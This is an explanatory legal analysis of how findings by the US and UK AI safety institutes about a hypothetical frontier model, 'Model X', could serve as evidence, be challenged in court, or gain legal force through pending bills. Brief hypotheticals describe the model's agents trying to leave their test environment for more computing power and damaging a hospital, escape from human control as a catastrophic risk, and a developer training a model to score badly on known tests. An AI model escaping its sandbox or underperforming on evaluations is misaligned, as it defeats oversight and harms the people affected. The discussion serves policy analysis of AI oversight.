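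CAISI might also rely on software, or another AI model, to score hundreds of test runs. In December 2025, federal rule-makers were considering a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wrote in a tentative note in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) that courts would screen such evidence before trial in essentially the same way as expert testimony. Under such a rule, a judge might want proof that the automatic scoring was reliable before a jury saw the scores.

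### The NIST reports that courts must exclude

Under 15 U.S.C. 281a, NIST can investigate why a structure that the general public uses or occupies has failed. Nobody may use any part of its report, as evidence or otherwise, in a lawsuit that seeks damages over something the report mentions, according to the U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2024). Congress passed this bar in 1985 and extended it in 2002 to investigations under the National Construction Safety Team Act, the law under which NIST produced its World Trade Center report.

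A developer would have a very weak case for applying the bar to Model X on the ground that the public "uses" AI models. The section covers "structural failures in structures" and requires NIST to consult local authorities before investigating, which makes sense for a collapsed walkway but not for software on remote servers. It also concerns the causes of a failure, whereas CAISI tests what a working model can do. The 2002 extension doesn't help the developer either, because it is about building disasters.

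The bar therefore does not cover an AI evaluation. Its existence slightly strengthens the hospital's position, because Congress had already kept NIST's building reports out of damages suits but did not do the same for AI evaluations when it legislated on NIST's AI work in 2021. Even for buildings, the bar covers only suits for damages, so a regulator seeking an order or a fine could argue that it may use the report.

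Congress could add AI evaluations to section 281a. Developers might then share more with CAISI, since people could not use its results to sue them for damages. But the hospital could lose the only independent test of Model X from before the accident.

### Why English courts exclude some findings

The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the rule that excluded hearsay from English civil courts, so judges only consider how reliable a second-hand statement is. But a different rule prevents parties from relying on another court's findings.

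The rule comes from *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), a case about a car crash. The driver of one car died before the trial, and his father had no other witness. The father tried to prove the other driver negligent by showing that magistrates had convicted him of careless driving. The Court of Appeal refused to consider the conviction, and the father lost.

A law reform committee later wrote that the decision "offends one's sense of justice", and in 1968 Parliament reversed it for criminal convictions. It still applies to other findings, and courts have used it to exclude the findings of a solicitors' disciplinary tribunal, a Greek court's judgment about who owned an art collection, and a senior judge's report on the supervision of the failed bank BCCI.

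In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle*, the High Court judge Leggatt (2013) thought it absurd to say that an earlier court's finding has no value as evidence in a later case. He thought the real reason for the rule excluding such findings is that a fair trial requires judges to form their own opinion of the evidence. If they relied on another judge's opinion, a party could lose because of how someone else had argued an earlier case.

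### Why an air accident report was admissible

Leggatt's case concerned a Tiger Moth biplane that crashed in Dorset in 2011, killing its passenger, Orlando Rogers. His family claimed that the pilot, Scott Hoyle, had tried to fly a loop too low and without proper training. Hoyle said that the rudder pedals had jammed. The government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had examined the wreckage, plotted the flight from GPS data and interviewed witnesses. To test whether the passenger's camera could have interfered with the controls, it had also seated a person of similar build in the aircraft with a similar camera.

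Hoyle argued that the AAIB's conclusions were inadmissible, just as a court's findings would be. Leggatt disagreed and admitted the whole report. A judge may use only the evidence the parties present, but an investigator also uses technical knowledge, direct observation and experience of earlier accidents. The investigator's opinion is therefore expert evidence, which can help a judge who lacks that knowledge.

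The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in March 2014. Sheehan (2014), who had appeared for the transport secretary, explained in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* that the special court rules for expert witnesses apply only to experts instructed for the case. The AAIB had written its report for another purpose, so the family did not need the court's permission to use it as expert evidence. The judge should read the whole of such a report and disregard any parts that needed no expertise.

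An English court would probably admit an AISI report on Model X for the same reason. AISI's staff, like the AAIB's inspectors, run their own tests and interpret the results with specialist knowledge.

How much a finding would prove depends on what AISI wrote. Leggatt discussed a rent dispute in which a court could consider an independent expert's earlier valuation, but it was of little help because the expert had given no reasons. A one-line announcement that Model X had crossed a threshold would have the same weakness. A report that described the 20 projects, the amount of human help and the six failures would be much more useful to the judge.

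The AAIB also has powers and duties that make its reports more reliable. It can summon witnesses and demand records, and it must let people comment on a draft that could harm their reputation. AISI has no such powers or duty, so the developer could argue that AISI had seen only part of the evidence. The 1995 Act also requires judges to consider whether a statement has passed through several people. That would weaken AISI's November figures as evidence of how much research AI does inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because AISI did not measure this itself.

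A court can also disagree with a much more formal body than AISI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, took action against two financial advisers because it judged their advice on pension transfers unsuitable. In *Fenech & Dunne v FCA* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found that most of the advice in the sample had been suitable, although it found other failings.

### Whether developers would stop cooperating

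Courts also have discretion to exclude an admissible report. In the Tiger Moth case, the transport department and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, asked the Court of Appeal to exclude the report. They argued that using it would harm future investigations, according to HFW (2014), the association's law firm. The court thought that cooperation with investigations would not fall significantly.

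The argument that using findings in court would discourage cooperation would be stronger for AISI than for the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another*, Clarke (2014) noted that the AAIB rarely needs to compel anyone because people usually cooperate. But it can compel them if they refuse. A developer that feared lawsuits, by contrast, could stop sending AISI its unreleased models.

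If the use of AISI's reports in court became a problem, Parliament could restrict it. It has already approved a similar restriction for shipping, in 2012 regulations that make parts of some marine accident reports inadmissible in cases about blame unless the court decides otherwise.

### What the developer knew

To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, and that this failure caused the harm. The announcement about Model X would mainly help show that the danger was foreseeable. After reading it, the developer could not credibly claim that nobody had expected the model to work for a week without supervision.

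However, the announcement does not mention hacking. If the institute's report had also recorded that Model X's agents tried to leave their test environment to find more computing power, it would have warned the developer of almost exactly what happened to the hospital.

Under American law, it is easier to use a finding to prove that a developer was warned of a danger than to prove the danger itself. If the hospital offers the report only to show that the developer had received it, the report is not hearsay, because its effect on the developer does not depend on whether it was correct. The hospital might therefore get the report before a jury for this purpose even if the judge doubted CAISI's conclusions.

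If the developer had responded to the report by adding safeguards, the report might help to show that it had acted responsibly. If it had ignored the report, a jury could find that it had been reckless and, in many states, award punitive damages on top of compensation for the hospital's losses. A finding that came after Friday's release could not show what the developer knew that day, but it might show that the developer should have warned its customers later.

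The hospital would still need computer logs or similar evidence to prove that Model X's agents caused the damage. The developer could also blame the customer for leaving the agents unsupervised.

### Misleading safety claims

A finding could also help a regulator before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

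Suppose the developer advertises that Model X "cannot do AI research without human help" after receiving CAISI's finding. The FTC could use the finding to argue that the claim was false and that the developer had no reasonable basis for it. The developer could respond with its own test results. A vague promise such as "we take safety seriously" would be much harder to prove false. Consumers cannot sue under section 5, though many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims.

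The FTC might have more trouble using CAISI's hacking tests, because a developer could argue that the legal protection for information given to NIST for its cybersecurity work covers their results.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can act against misleading commercial practices under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. An AISI finding could serve as evidence in such a case.

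Investors could also use a finding as evidence. American securities law forbids misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. A developer might mislead investors by warning that governments "may" one day find dangerous abilities in its models when CAISI had already reported one. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of a similar case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, to proceed. Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed the data of users of its Google+ social network.

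Saying nothing is safer for the developer. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence breaks the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Investors who sue must also show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

### Unpublished findings

If CAISI had tested Model X after the administration halted the center's publications in June 2026, a litigant could still use the unpublished finding to prove what the developer knew. But the customer who left Model X unsupervised and the investors who bought the developer's shares would have had no warning from it.

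The hospital's lawyers might also not know the report existed, but they could ask for any such report when the two sides exchange documents before trial. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would not normally override a court order to hand it over, though the judge could limit who read it. If the report were classified, the government could try to stop its use entirely.

### Whether the testers could give evidence

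The jury might have to read the report without hearing from anyone who wrote it. *Testimony by Employees and the Production of Documents in Legal Proceedings*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars Commerce Department staff from testifying or handing over documents about their work unless the department's lawyers agree. The hospital would have to apply in writing at least 30 days in advance and show that it could not reasonably get the information elsewhere. The lawyers would then consider the department's interests, including whether testimony would draw it into controversies unrelated to its mission.

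Even with permission, CAISI's current staff could normally testify only about facts they knew personally. They may give expert opinions only for the federal government or for a party that the Justice Department represents. Commerce Department lawyers can make an exception in special circumstances, but not if the testimony would be against the government's interests.

If a judge orders a CAISI tester to testify anyway, the regulations require the tester to "respectfully decline". They cite *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), in which the Supreme Court held that an FBI agent was not in contempt for obeying the attorney general's order to withhold documents. The hospital could challenge the department's refusal in federal court, but that would take time.

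These rules would favour the FTC over the hospital. The FTC is part of the federal government, so a CAISI tester could appear as its expert. California's attorney general could not count on the same help in a case about a broken safety framework. The hospital could hire a former CAISI employee, but that person could not base an opinion on non-public information about Model X from their old job. An independent expert who repeated the tests might be more useful, if the developer still had the same version of the model.

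No equivalent regulation covers AISI's staff, though the government could ask a court to protect sensitive information. Sheehan warned after the Tiger Moth case that parties might use witness summonses to bring the experts behind official reports to court. A few such lawsuits could take up a lot of time at an institute with roughly 100 staff.

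## Whether a developer could challenge a finding in court

A developer that thinks the announcement about Model X is wrong might ask a court to set it aside before anyone uses it as evidence. An American court would probably refuse to hear the case as long as the finding had no legal effect. An English court would be more willing to hear it but would have little to correct.

### The American test for final agency action

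The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people sue over a federal agency's "final agency action" if they have no other adequate remedy in court. The Supreme Court set out the modern test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts that wanted water from a federal reservoir challenged a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion on how running the reservoir would affect endangered fish. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Hickman (2023) notes that the court presented this test as a summary of its earlier cases.

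The wildlife opinion in *Bennett v. Spear* could be challenged in court, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. The opinion advised another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, but the bureau could lawfully harm the protected fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions. Officials who ignored those conditions risked fines and prison.

CAISI's announcement about Model X would probably complete its decision-making, unless CAISI had tested an early version and described the results as provisional. In *Ocean County Landfill Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011), the Third Circuit appeals court refused to review an EPA letter because it was only one step towards a permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The developer would have much more trouble showing that the announcement had legal consequences.

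### Why tobacco companies lost and peat miners won

In a 1993 report, the EPA classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued. A federal judge found that the EPA had unlawfully left the industry off an advisory committee, and he struck out the report's first six chapters.

The Fourth Circuit overturned his ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), without deciding whether the EPA had broken the committee rule. The law behind the report limited the EPA to doing research and providing information, so the report placed no duties on anyone. Other agencies had restricted smoking partly because of the report, but they were free to "embrace or disregard" it. The court added that if pressure on third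 parties were enough to allow a lawsuit, people could sue over almost any government publication.

A CAISI announcement about Model X would be much like the EPA's smoking report, because CAISI also does research without regulating, and customers and officials could decide for themselves how to respond to its finding. The developer would usually have to wait and challenge whatever action an official took next. In the smoking case, the government's lawyers suggested that the tobacco companies might have sued over a ban on smoking in government vehicles, which relied partly on the report.

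That route may be narrower if the next step is an export order, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions. The developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The June 2026 lawsuit over Anthropic's models ended before a judge ruled on such a claim.

In *The Chemours Company FC, LLC v. EPA* (2024), the Third Circuit followed the tobacco ruling. The EPA had published a health advisory giving a safe drinking water level for a chemical Chemours uses. Utah required companies to meet the levels in EPA advisories before they could inject waste underground, so Chemours argued that the advisory had legal force there. The court held that any legal force came from Utah's decision to adopt the advisory.

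If California banned the release of any model that CAISI placed above a threshold, a finding that Model X was above it would bar the developer from releasing the model. A federal court might still refuse to review CAISI's finding, and the developer would then have to challenge California's law or its enforcement.

The companies in *Army Corps v. Hawkes* (2016) had more success. They wanted to mine peat on land in Minnesota, but the Army Corps of Engineers formally determined that the land contained federally protected waters because its wetlands were connected to a river about 120 miles away. Mining without a permit could then cost the companies up to $37,500 a day in penalties.

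The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) held that the companies could challenge the determination immediately. A finding of no protected waters would have bound both the Corps and the EPA for five years and shielded the companies from government enforcement. The Corps instead found protected waters, and denying the companies that protection was a legal consequence. The court also rejected the argument that the companies could mine first and defend themselves later.

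The Fourth Circuit accepted that the smoking report affected "the livelihood of thousands", yet it had no power to hear the case, so the size of the practical harm does not explain the different results. A finding about Model X would resemble the peat case only if it affected the developer's legal risk. For example, the Federal Trade Commission might promise not to bring safety cases over any model that CAISI had cleared. A finding against Model X would then deny its developer that protection.

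An agency's statement can also be reviewable if it is worded as an order, even if the agency has no power to give one. In her August ruling, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth's post telling military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic was final agency action, although no statute supported it. Otherwise, she reasoned, agencies could avoid review by exceeding their powers. Hegseth could also enforce the post quietly by withholding future contracts, and CAISI has no such leverage. On one claim, Lin ruled for the government as to agencies, including the Commerce Department, for which the record showed no final action, according to MeriTalk.

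### Findings that advise the president

Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and challenged how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The Commerce secretary reported the count to the president, who then told Congress how many seats each state should have.

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the commerce secretary's census report was not final because it did not bind the president. Courts could not review the president's own action under the Administrative Procedure Act either, because the president is not an agency. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the court applied the same reasoning to a commission's list of military bases to close, even though the president could only accept or reject the whole list.

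CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which reported the census. If CAISI sent its finding about Model X to Trump and he ordered a delay, the developer could not sue either CAISI or Trump under the Act. It could still sue the officials who carried out the order and argue that the president lacked the power to issue it, as the steel companies did when they sued Commerce Secretary Sawyer in 1952. A judge could decide that case without considering whether CAISI had tested the model properly. The developer also could not sue to enforce the review process in Executive Order 14409, because the order disclaims any enforceable rights.

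### Damage to reputation

The Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away a person's liberty or property, but reputation alone is neither. In 1972, police chiefs in the Louisville, Kentucky, area sent about 800 merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters". It included Edward Davis, whom no court had convicted of shoplifting. He sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Paul v. Davis* (1976).

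The court had sided with a Wisconsin woman in 1971, after officials posted a notice describing her as an excessive drinker and banning anyone from selling her liquor. The notice had also taken away her legal right to buy liquor. Courts therefore look for "stigma-plus", meaning harm to reputation combined with the loss of a legal benefit.

If customers abandoned Model X because of CAISI's announcement, its developer would have suffered stigma but not the loss of a legal benefit. A rule barring federal agencies from using models above CAISI's threshold might cause that loss, depending on how much federal work it closed off to the developer.

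In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of vehicle sensors, in a case about a similar label. The defence secretary had put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain government contracts. The court ruled that the Pentagon should have told Hesai in advance, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Akin's *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Hesai's law firm, describes this as the first such ruling for companies on the list.

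Companies don't always win these cases. Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim by the drone maker DJI, which stayed on the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

A chance to reply can also prevent factual mistakes. The Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic relied mainly on the idea that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to the deployed models, and Lin found that it could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if the department had asked. CAISI might make a similar mistake by testing Model X with research tools that customers would never receive, and the developer would probably notice at once.

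Courts also examine the facts behind a label with legal consequences. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in Washington temporarily blocked the Pentagon on 7 August from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. He compared such a listing to a "scarlet letter" and, according to Ropes & Gray, found factual defects in all three of the government's reasons.

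### Asking CAISI for a correction

The developer could ask CAISI to correct its report. Under the Information Quality Act, part of a December 2000 spending law, federal agencies must let affected people request corrections to information the agencies have disseminated. Influential scientific results should also be open enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce, according to government guidelines. The developer might complain, for instance, that CAISI had not explained how it chose its 20 research projects.

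The agency decides both the complaint and any appeal. In 2019 the White House budget office told agencies to answer requests within 120 days, a deadline that would fall long after Model X's planned release. A developer that challenged the answer in court would probably lose, because the Fourth Circuit held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Act gives private parties no legal right to correct information. The salt industry had sued over government statements linking salt to high blood pressure.

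### Challenging AISI in the English courts

English judicial review has no equivalent of the American final-action test. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the public importance of the Takeover Panel's work made the Panel subject to review, even though it then supervised company takeovers without statutory powers. AISI's lack of a statute would therefore not stop the developer of Model X from bringing a claim.

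Courts can also correct legal mistakes in non-binding official advice. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), Victoria Gillick challenged the legality of health department advice that doctors could, in exceptional cases, give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords rejected her claim by three votes to two, but Lord Bridge said that courts could declare a department's published advice wrong in law. He thought they should do so only in rare cases.

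In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court clarified the test for whether a government policy is unlawful. A man with convictions for child sex offences unsuccessfully challenged guidance to police about telling members of the public of such convictions, arguing that it did not do enough to make the police consult him first. The home secretary had issued the guidance under common law powers, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2021), and AISI also relies on non-statutory powers. vLex's *A v. SSHD* explains that a court asks whether a policy authorises, approves or encourages unlawful conduct by the people it addresses. The court rejected a wider test, based on the risk of unlawful results, in a companion case that day, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *R(BF(Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

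The test would rarely help the developer, because a statement that Model X can carry out week-long research projects is not an instruction to anyone. It might help if AISI also advised British customers that they could lawfully stop paying for the model when their contracts required them to pay.

The developer could more plausibly complain that AISI had treated it unfairly. In *R (A) v Secretary of State*, the Supreme Court said that a person whom officials treat unfairly in an individual case has a remedy whether or not the underlying policy is lawful.

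The leading case on fairness before publication is *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), which concerned government inspectors investigating Robert Maxwell's publishing company. Lord Denning said that their report could "ruin reputations or careers", so the inspectors had to give people "a fair opportunity for correcting or contradicting" criticism first. The longer extract on TaxTMI, a legal database, shows that this duty applied even though the inspectors were administrators and not judges. But the court ruled against the directors, who had wanted assurances about the procedure before they would answer questions.

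Officials now often send people the passages of a draft report that criticise them, so that they can comment. Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics* explains this practice, which lawyers call "Maxwellisation". Fairness does not always require it. In *R v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry & Ors*, summarised by Maitland Chambers, a man complained that inspectors had finished their report without his written response, which had not arrived after five years. The court found no evidence that his response would have changed their minds.

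The Pergamon inspectors had statutory powers, but Lord Denning's reasoning depended on the damage their report could do, so a court would probably apply it to AISI. What fairness requires might depend on the content of the finding. An allegation of misconduct, such as that the developer hid a model's ability from AISI, would call for a chance to reply, more so than a description of the product, such as that the model can do week-long research projects. AISI already gives developers its test results, which may satisfy most of the duty to act fairly.

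If AISI published such an accusation without warning, a court could declare that AISI had acted unfairly. A court that learned of the plan in time might delay publication. A court would be very unlikely to repeat the tests, and it could not order AISI to find that Model X was below the threshold. The developer would have to bring its claim promptly, and normally within three months.

### The trade-off between force and challenge

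The argument that legal force brings legal challenges has five steps.

1. American courts review a finding only if it has legal consequences. English courts can review one without them but can offer little more than a declaration or a fresh decision.
2. AISI's and CAISI's findings currently have no direct legal consequences.
3. A developer therefore has little chance of overturning one.
4. A law that delayed or banned a release because of a finding would give the finding legal consequences.
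5. The developer could then expect notice, reasons and a right to challenge the finding in court.

An institute whose findings had legal force would therefore be less free to announce them quickly. Under current law, AISI could publish its finding about Model X on Monday. If that finding automatically blocked Friday's release, AISI might first have to show the developer its evidence and consider a reply. Seeing the evidence could also help the developer train its next model to do badly on the same tests, although an institute could reveal its results while keeping some of the tasks secret.

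Legal force is less likely to bring a right of challenge in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Congress can restrict judicial review, as it did for export controls, and a state can attach duties to a federal finding even if federal courts will not review that finding. British courts resist Parliament's attempts to exclude review, as the Supreme Court did in *Privacy International* (2019).

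Even if a developer could challenge a finding in court, it could remain bound for months. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not decide the case until September. A developer that won after five months might find that customers had stopped using Model X.

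For the institutes, a developer's right to respond would also make their findings stronger evidence in court.

### Market damage without a remedy

A finding can badly hurt a company even if it has no legal force. Model X's customers might cancel their orders, and investors might withdraw from a planned share sale. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports business interests in court, raised this objection in the tobacco case. According to its account of *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*, it argued that companies should be able to challenge a federal label that says their product causes cancer.

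*Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* (Hylas, 2017) criticises *Bennett* for effectively preventing courts from reviewing non-binding agency statements before enforcement begins. The problem is worse with CAISI because it never enforces anything, so if no other agency acted, the developer could never challenge the finding in court.

In the United States, a developer could not sue the government for damages for libel or misrepresentation over a finding, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes those claims. The developer might have a constitutional claim if officials published the finding to punish it for criticising the government. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

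In England the developer could sue the government for libel, but it would have to show serious financial loss. The government could defend itself by proving that the finding was true or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

The Fourth Circuit's worry about endless lawsuits is a good reason to protect general research, but a weaker reason to protect a report about one company's product, since far fewer people could claim that such a report had harmed them. But the damage from a finding about Model X is hard to predict. A government laboratory's finding that the model can do a week of research unaided might attract some customers, while a finding that its safeguards are weak would be more likely to drive them away.

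An American developer has almost no legal remedy for an honest mistake in a finding, but that doesn't mean courts should review every finding. The institutes could catch many mistakes before they reached the market by sending the developer a draft and publishing its reply beside the final report. Neither step would require a new law.

### When an outsider thinks a model did cross the threshold

If CAISI instead announced that Model X had not crossed the threshold, and a research group sued because it thought the tests were too easy, an American court would probably reject that lawsuit too. The announcement would have no legal consequences, and the group would have to show that it had suffered a concrete injury. If a negative finding protected the developer from enforcement, as in the peat case, people whom Model X had harmed or was about to harm would have a stronger claim.

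English courts often let campaign groups bring cases in the public interest. Such a group would still need to show that AISI had made a legal error or reached an irrational conclusion. Scientific disagreement alone would not be enough. The group could not rely on *Pergamon*, which protects people whom a report criticises.

The group could run its own tests after Friday's release, but the public version of Model X might refuse tasks that the institute's version had attempted. It could also ask for CAISI's records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued the Trump administration around the start of September for information about its framework for reviewing AI models. The nonprofit complained of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds'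 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A win would produce documents but would not overturn any decision based on the framework.

An outsider can also sue the developer instead of the tester. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), citing Politico, reported that a coalition of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco in November under California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits asked the court to stop the companies from developing anything more powerful than their best existing systems, or deploying programs designed to improve themselves autonomously.

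The lawsuit does not depend on a finding by either institute, though a company could offer a favourable one in its defence. The nonprofits may find it harder to show that they can sue, since private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. They argue in their complaint that the threat of AI hacking forces companies and individuals to spend more on protecting their networks.

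## Proposals to give findings legal force

A court cannot give a finding legal force unless a law provides for it. Parliament or Congress would have to pass a statute to make a finding about one model bind every developer, and neither had done so by early December 2026. Some of the proposals before them would only make the institute or the center permanent, while others would let an official shut a model down.

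### Bills to make the US center permanent

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the bill closest to giving CAISI its own statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice CAISI's regular allocation. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

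The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would give the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Developers would still submit models under voluntary agreements, and the director could choose whether to publish the results. A finding about a model would place no duty on its developer.

The finding might even have less effect than it would today. The bill would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer gave the center to regulate the developer's related activities, whereas NIST's existing protection covers only its cybersecurity work. The Commerce Department might therefore be unable to rely on CAISI's tests of Model X when sending an is-informed letter. The government could argue that the bar does not apply because the center produced the results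 itself, but the bill's wording does not settle the point. A hospital suing the developer would not face this obstacle, because a private lawsuit is not government regulation.

The bill would also help the center's findings reach senior officials. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security, including their capabilities. The definition could include the automation of AI research, but it would only determine which systems the center studied.

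Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in February 2026. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices", and it would assess AI systems using public or volunteered information. None of its listed functions would give its findings legal consequences.

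### Licensed auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft they published on 4 June. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an "independent verification organization" to audit them. CAISI would have certified these auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so it would have made binding decisions about auditors rather than models. Developers would not have had to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer.

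For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Several leading House Democrats on AI policy rejected it, saying that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

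The FRONTIER Act would move the licensing of auditors to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not mention CAISI. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to keep a licensed verifier, which would report on them at least every six months.

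A critical report would automatically require the developer to tell the verifier within 14 days what it was doing about each recommendation, and to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Ignoring these deadlines could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The report would be binding in the narrow sense that the developer would have to respond to it, but the sponsors' summary lists no duty to follow the verifier's recommendations.

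The verifier would also have a strong reason to be strict with its client. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

An institute's finding could affect this process indirectly. If CAISI announced that Model X could do week-long research projects, the under secretary could order an assessment outside the six-month cycle. The bill would also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke a promise in its framework to accept CAISI's findings would face a heavier penalty than under California's law, which the bill would largely displace.

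### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to letting a finding stop a model. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Violating it could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

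Only the secretary's finding would have legal force. A private verifier that concluded a model posed such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could decline to act on that conclusion or on a report from CAISI. If the secretary had already published methods for assessing the risk, staff would have to apply them to the model before a final order, and CAISI would be an obvious choice for that work.

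CAISI's finding about Model X would not meet the bill's legal test by itself. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and neither lists AI research as a danger. The secretary would need evidence that Model X's research ability made a listed danger, such as a major cyberattack or an escape from human control, likely and imminent. Such evidence might be that the model's agents had already broken out of a test.

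If the secretary had that evidence, the Friday release could become illegal within a day. The secretary can issue a provisional order before the full finding, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the developer could wait more than a month to bring an ordinary legal challenge. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it on new findings.

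The order would cover modified versions of Model X and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would prevent the developer from avoiding the order by releasing a slightly updated version, but it may not address the main danger of automated research. Model X could design a successor's architecture and write the training code without supplying any of the training data, and the order would not cover that successor. To prevent this, the secretary would have to restrict the developer's internal use of Model X.

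Section 8 would also become the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic his June letter on the ground that military intelligence services might obtain its models. But Anthropic could have argued in court that his real reason was fear of a catastrophe, and so he had used the wrong power.

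Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, get alarming results and still release the model.

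Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter check on 7 October. Under her framework, NIST would write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An adverse audit would presumably delay a release. The framework is an outline, not a bill, and MeriTalk's summary doesn't explain who would enforce the audits.

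### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills was law at the start of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Science Committee's bills had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte still hoped for a combined vote in December. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

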